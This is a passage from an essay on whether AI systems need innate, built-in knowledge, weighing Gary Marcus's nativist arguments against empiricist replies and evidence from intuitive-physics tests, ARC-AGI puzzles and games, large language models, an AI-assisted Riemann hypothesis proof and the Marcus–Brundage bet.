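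The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that learning systems only move human ingenuity into the design of the network, the training routine and the data. He cites a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and they perceive colours as constant in changing light. Engineers could build in colour constancy or collect and label enough images to teach it, and Brooks regards both as ways of putting knowledge in. He also wanted to count everything a system uses, including energy. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

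Brooks is right that somebody has to design the learner, but not all design work supports Marcus's argument equally. A training routine that works for a thousand subjects commits its designer to much less than a built-in theory of objects does. Brooks makes a stronger point about data. He notes that a network may need billions of examples where a person needs a handful, and Sutton's only answer is more computation.

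Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, read the history differently. He agreed that researchers had thrown out most of the human knowledge they tried to build in, but thought the small part they kept, such as convolution, was as important to modern AI as computation. He pointed out that even Go programs rely on the prior knowledge that the game is zero-sum and fully observable. He saw the world's complexity as a reason to build in priors, because search and learning would be hopeless without them. Sutton could accept convolution, which he mentions as one of the few notions that modern vision systems retain, but his rule gives no way to predict which ideas will survive.

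Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, took a position between Marcus and LeCun. He debated Marcus in Montreal on 23 December 2019, at an event called *The Best Way Forward For AI*. Bengio accepted that learning systems need priors, but wanted them to be few and general. His 2017 paper *The Consciousness Prior*, on the reading list for the debate, proposes the prior that useful high-level statements about the world each involve only a few variables. For example, "If you drop the glass, it will break" relates two events and leaves out everything else in the room. A network with this prior would favor sparse relations of that kind but have no built-in knowledge of glass. This is more structure than LeCun wanted, but much less specific than a built-in theory of objects.

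### Is evolution just more learning?

Some empiricists respond to the evidence from infants by saying that evolution is itself a form of learning, over a longer time. Marcus calls this one of the weakest rejoinders he has heard. He replies that it stretches "learning" to cover everything both sides believe in, and that one might as well say rock formations are learned. Evolution produces creatures with prior knowledge, so it can't be an alternative to it.

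Marcus is right that a foal hasn't learned to walk if it can walk because its ancestors evolved the ability. But the rejoinder is stronger if it is about where a machine's priors should come from. Evolution found the foal's priors without anyone designing them, so perhaps an automatic search could find a machine's. Sutton makes a similar point when he writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Marcus's definition allows for this, since he counts simulated evolution as another way of building in knowledge. But it weakens his practical advice, because engineers have less reason to take priors from developmental psychology if a search can discover them.

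### Learning that objects persist

Objects are the first item on the list, and researchers have tested them more directly than most of the others. PLATO, a DeepMind system that Luis Piloto and colleagues described in 2022, had object representations built in. The researchers supplied masks that marked out each object in a video, and PLATO encoded and tracked each one separately and learned to predict how they would move and interact. It learned several principles of physics, including that objects persist when hidden and don't pass through one another. It showed signs of learning these principles after only 28 hours of video. Similar networks that encoded the whole scene at once did much worse.

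PLATO therefore started with objects but learned how they behave. That fits the modest nativism Marcus attributes to Spelke and the psychologist Susan Carey, in which experience fills in thin innate "cores". PLATO also had help picking out the objects, and it trained on simple computer-generated scenes much like those in its tests.

V-JEPA, a video network from LeCun's group at Meta, had no such help. Its encoder turns video into a set of numbers called a representation, and its predictor learns to fill in the representation of whatever the researchers have hidden, without having to predict individual pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested what the network had learned by adapting a method that psychologists use with infants, who tend to look longer at events that shouldn't happen.

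The network watches two nearly identical videos. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out the other side, and in the other it never reappears. At each moment $t$, the network predicts the representation of the coming frames, $\hat{z}_t$, and then encodes the real ones as $z_t$. Its surprise is the distance between the two:

$$\text{surprise}_t = d(\hat{z}_t, z_t)$$

The network is correct if its predictions are less accurate for the impossible video than for the possible one, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, which Marcus helped create. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks.

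V-JEPA was good at object permanence, the principle that hidden things still exist, but the researchers found no significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity and collisions. The main scores are also best cases, because the researchers used the length of preceding video that gave the highest accuracy for each model and each principle.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that deep learning doesn't need core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. This seems right for object permanence in short, simple videos. V-JEPA has some built-in structure. For example, it predicts representations instead of pixels. But none of this structure is specific to objects. V-JEPA also didn't need an enormous amount of data. It did better than chance after 128 hours of video and reached high scores with 1,289. An infant awake ten hours a day would need a little over four months to see that much, and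 psychologists have reported object permanence at five months. The comparison is rough, because V-JEPA learned from online tutorials, which show many more things than a nursery.

The result did not carry over to a harder test. IntPhys 2 has moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstructions. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to find out whether a child's own view of the world would teach a network more. They trained a version of V-JEPA on recordings from head cameras that three children wore between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and compared it with three other networks:

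| Tested on IntPhys 2 | Training video | Hours of video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's head cameras | 472 | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mixed collection | Over 1.7 million | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | Children's head cameras | 472 | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| People | – | – | 96% |

All four networks scored close to chance. The one with thousands of times more video did no better than the others, which counts against the idea that more data alone will solve the problem. But none of the four had a built-in concept of objects, so the test can't show that one would have helped. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks may also need to act, as children do when they move their heads or push things and find out what happens. The 472 hours are also far less than a child sees in those years.

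### Raising networks like chicks

A fair comparison between an animal and a machine would give both the same experience from the start. This can be done with chicks but not with babies. In earlier experiments, researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. The chicks could still recognise it from new angles, which could be evidence of an inborn ability to represent objects.

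In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood simulated the chambers and trained vision transformers on images of what a chick would see there. A vision transformer is a general-purpose network with even less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional one. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles too. So a general learner doesn't need more experience than a newborn animal to learn this skill.

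The chicks' early success doesn't by itself show innate knowledge, because they could have learned the skill as the networks did. But the networks did have some priors. Their training method treats images that occur close together in time as views of the same thing, which is similar to the "spatiotemporal contiguity" on Marcus's list. Bengio would probably consider this the right sort of general prior. The experiment also covers only the ability to recognise an object from a new angle, and doesn't explain how chicks come to prefer faces or the movements of living things.

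### Puzzles that assume core knowledge

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In its first two versions, each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on concepts such as counting, movement and sameness. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly ARC Prize contest, children typically acquire this core knowledge before they are four. Because the solver sees only a few examples of each rule, the puzzles are a good place to look for the benefits of priors.

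*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, using pattern detectors based on core knowledge to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the benchmark, in about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger report that it cost $0.000035 per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what the leading 2025 entries cost.

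The AlexNot paper describes the score as on a par with those entries, which is generous. ARC Prize lists the top three at 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%, and those results are for a private set of puzzles, not the public one. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning 2026 entry scored 91.25% on the private set. AlexNot is better evidence about cost than about what such priors can achieve. It may also be useful alongside neural systems, since combining it with the one that won in 2025 produced a score of 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

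Since AlexNot combines core knowledge with symbols and search, we can't tell from its score how much the core knowledge contributes. A learner can also pick up the same concepts from the puzzles, because the organisers designed the public training set to expose solvers to all of them. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its design includes the layout of the grids but no concepts such as counting. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about half of AlexNot's score. Faisal reports that a larger network, with 76 million parameters and also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is more than AlexNot and its neural partner achieved together.

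## How the forecast fared against large models

In his 2018 paper, Marcus expected language, three-dimensional scenes and social games such as *Diplomacy* each to need its own innate machinery. This is the closest the paper comes to a forecast. It sets no deadline and names no task that a lightly structured machine could never do, but a system that handled one of these three areas well without such machinery would count against his view. Marcus also listed things that people could do and the AlphaGo family could not. A Go player can say whether a position is symmetrical, or where to play to lose territory on purpose. "Most tellingly", he thought, people quickly learn the rules of games they have never seen.

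### GPT-2 as a test of Locke

Two years later Marcus committed himself further. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay from January 2020, Marcus treated it as an especially powerful test of Locke's view. He conceded that "true empiricism is a strawman", because nothing can literally be a blank slate, but he thought GPT-2 came "awfully close". In the terms of his formula, it compares with AlphaZero roughly like this:

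| Variable | AlphaZero | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms ($a$) | Tree search and a rule for adjusting weights | A rule for adjusting weights |
| Formats ($r$) | Game rules, board layout, convolution | Text as a sequence of word pieces, and a transformer to process it |
| Knowledge ($k$) | Little beyond the rules | None about language or the world |
| Experience ($e$) | Millions of games against itself | 40 gigabytes of human writing |

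GPT-2 had no built-in grammar, categories of noun and verb, or concepts of space, time or objects. Marcus still found its sentences almost always grammatical. But when he added one trophy to two, GPT-2 gave a total of five, and when he put one cookie on each of four plates, it answered 24 cookies. He concluded that GPT-2, as an experiment in Locke's hypothesis that knowledge comes from experience, had so far failed.

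Marcus also wrote that if a system without syntactic trees could really converse and reason, it would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics". In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, he added that models able to infer how language relates to the world would be "enormous evidence in favor of Locke's Empiricism". These are much better criteria for judging the forecast than anything in the 2018 paper.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) gave an example of the structure he thought was missing. A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, so the last digit is always 0. A person who has seen the same examples copies 1111 correctly, but the network typically answers 1110, because the connections that produce the last digit have only been trained to output 0. The network has learned to copy each digit separately instead of learning one rule for all of them. "Operations over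 variables", from the list of ten, would fix this, but so would a non-symbolic network that reused one set of weights for every digit, for much the same reason that a convolutional network recognises a pattern anywhere on a board.

The main claim of that paper is that AI systems must reason over detailed, structured models of the world, or they "will forever resemble GPT-2". The claim is about what a capable system contains, whether designers built the models in or the system learned them, so it could be true even if the 2018 expectation is false.

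### Why text differs from self-play

AlphaZero learned from games it generated itself, without human opinions about chess, whereas GPT-2 learned from sentences written by people, who have whatever innate equipment humans have. If infants start with a concept of objects, that concept has shaped what adults write about cups, doors and lost keys. A network can pick it up from the text, so designers don't have to build it in and the network doesn't have to work it out from raw perception. Marcus made part of this point when he noted that a great deal of human knowledge had entered GPT-2 indirectly through its data.

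A successful language model can refute the claim that a machine needs innate grammar or an innate theory of mind, but it can't show that a learner could get as far from sights and sounds alone, which is closer to what Locke had in mind. It also tells us little about children. In *Will future deep learning models...*, Pinker doubted that bigger models would stop making GPT-3's blunders, and argued that even if they did, this would not show that human language works the same way.

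### Language and *Diplomacy*

By 2020, Marcus's 2018 expectation had failed on fluency. By his own evidence, GPT-2 wrote grammatical English without innate operations on syntactic trees. That left the question of understanding. In *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described a recurring cycle in which Marcus shows that a model fails at something trivial, and a bigger model of the same kind then does it without trouble.

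Alexander was right about failures like the trophies and cookies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model in September 2026, reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

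Marcus's objection to Sutton's "bitter lesson" is now much weaker. He had argued that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, were closed-ended, and that computation gave patchy results in open-ended areas such as conversation.

The result in *Diplomacy* is more mixed. Meta's 2022 program Cicero used a language model to negotiate with the other players in English and a separate planning module to predict what each player would do and choose moves accordingly. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than double the human players' average. Cicero's success fits Marcus's expectation fairly well, because its designers built in a procedure for reasoning about other players instead of leaving that to the language model.

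By 2025 a program could at least play Diplomacy without such a module. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and colleagues set up the full game, including the negotiations, so that general language models could play without special training. However, the models played only against each other, so the experiment doesn't show that any of them could play as well against people as Cicero did.

### Learning unfamiliar games

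ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability that Marcus had found most revealing. Earlier versions of ARC-AGI used static puzzles, while this one uses small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers tried to limit the games to concepts from core knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

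ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long sessions. With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So it now learns at least this kind of game from less experience than most people need, not counting what it learned beforehand.

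Astra's notes are relevant to Marcus's case for symbols because Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote one program to find routes through a maze game with guards, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote search programs when it needed them, whereas DeepMind had to build search into AlphaZero. That is closer to how Marcus thinks people come to look ahead in games, although Astra had presumably seen plenty of human-written search code in training.

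The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The forecast is hard to score mainly because OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe Astra's architecture or training data. Outsiders can't tell how much it practiced on similar games or whether its designers added special structure. GPT-2 was far less capable, but it was a clearer test of Locke's view because its design was public.

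### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the proof at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result.

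Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would generalise. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that people had built over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable, and answers there are much harder to verify. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he considers an amazing feat of brute force that led to little else. He also repeated Alpöge's claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real one is about 60,000.

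Marcus is right that Claude and Lean together form a hybrid. Lean had much the same role as the rules of chess in AlphaZero. It determines which steps are legal and whether the proof is complete, but not which steps are promising. Mathlib contributes more, since it supplies definitions and proven theorems. But both are tools outside the model, and human mathematicians use them too. The proof is therefore good evidence for combining neural networks with symbols, but weak evidence that a network needs symbolic machinery built in before it learns.

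### How much data, and how reliable?

Large models need far more data than children do. GPT-2's training text comes to nearly 7 billion words, assuming about six bytes a word. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for training language models on realistic amounts of text, allows at most 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by the age of 13. GPT-2 had nearly 70 times as many, and later models have had trillions.

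The competition also produced a result that favours empiricists. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) reports that the winning entries did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. They used a modified transformer with no built-in grammar. The number of words a child hears may thus be enough for a network to learn much of grammar, though these tests demand far less reasoning than Astra can do. However, Marcus reports that eight-month-olds in his laboratory learned abstract rules from two minutes of an artificial language. Large models have weakened the case that built-in structure is indispensable, but it may still reduce the amount of data a learner needs.

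Reliability is another weakness. In a September post, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus predicted that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks and do best where people or programs can verify the answers. In November, he complained in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that language models were still unreliable and poor at following instructions. He cited studies that found a lack of return on investment in them, though poor returns can have causes other than unreliability. But as with the tests of intuitive physics, the failure of systems that lack a built-in structure doesn't show that the structure would have helped.

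### Is a learned hybrid still a hybrid?

In his September post, Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, often against hostile critics. Four years earlier, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had suggested a different interpretation of such abilities.

Browning and LeCun, in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols but denied that designers have to hard-code the ability. In their view, our ancestors developed symbols fairly late, as tools for communicating and cooperating, and people learn to use them through general mechanisms. They thought a network could likewise learn from examples of symbols in use.

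In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He argued that how a system develops is a separate question from how it works once it has developed. He also said that "of course" symbol manipulation could be learned, and that he had never claimed otherwise. He thought it unlikely because neural networks kept failing to acquire it, while infants showed signs of it before any schooling. He concluded that either symbol manipulation is innate or something else innate makes it possible to learn.

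Marcus is right to separate the two questions, but doing so undermines much of his 2018 argument. The innate "something else" could be a general learning mechanism, and empiricists like Buckner have always accepted innate mechanisms of that kind. Marcus sorted systems into those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that can't learn it even with adequate training. In 2022 he put deep learning in the third group. One of his examples was Minerva, then the latest mathematical language model, which struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

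If Astra's shorthand is as dependable as it looks, Astra has learned its symbols, as Browning and LeCun expected neural networks to do. Marcus would then be right that symbols are useful, but the result would count against his case for innateness unless OpenAI built in something it hasn't announced. Marcus says "THE key question" is still how robust the ability is.

His argument from efficiency has held up better. He attributes the power of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, partly to carefully designed representations of molecules. He also notes that LeCun's plan for AI has six built-in modules, including a hard-wired measure of the system's discomfort. The two men disagree about how much to build in, but LeCun is also critical of today's language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that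 LeCun told an audience in April that these models are not the future of AI and that their command of language fools people into thinking they are smart.

### The bet with Brundage

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing Pulitzer-calibre books, and converting published proofs into a form a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

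The bet remains open. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Marcus is a party to the bet, and his assessment looks strict on video games after Astra's results, although "almost any new video game" covers much more than ARC-AGI-3. The judges must also consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, so AI could get credit for one that nobody has attempted.

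Neither outcome would settle the argument about innateness, because the terms don't restrict how much structure a winning system may have. Many of Marcus's recent criticisms, such as his complaint that language models make too little money, wouldn't settle it either. Marcus admits that the high valuations of the companies making these models lasted much longer than he expected.

### Silver's return to learning without human data

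David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is now attempting something closer to a test of Locke's blank slate. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has invested in his company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the plan for Sequoia, another investor: "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent would learn everything from the consequences of its own actions, starting with basic movement and eventually rediscovering language and science.

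The agent's success would be much stronger evidence for empiricism than anything a language model has done, because the agent could not have absorbed its concepts from human writing. But Huang and Lin also say that it would learn in "a world built to teach it", so a critic could fairly ask how much of what the agent discovers was designed into that world, just as the rules of chess were given to AlphaZero.
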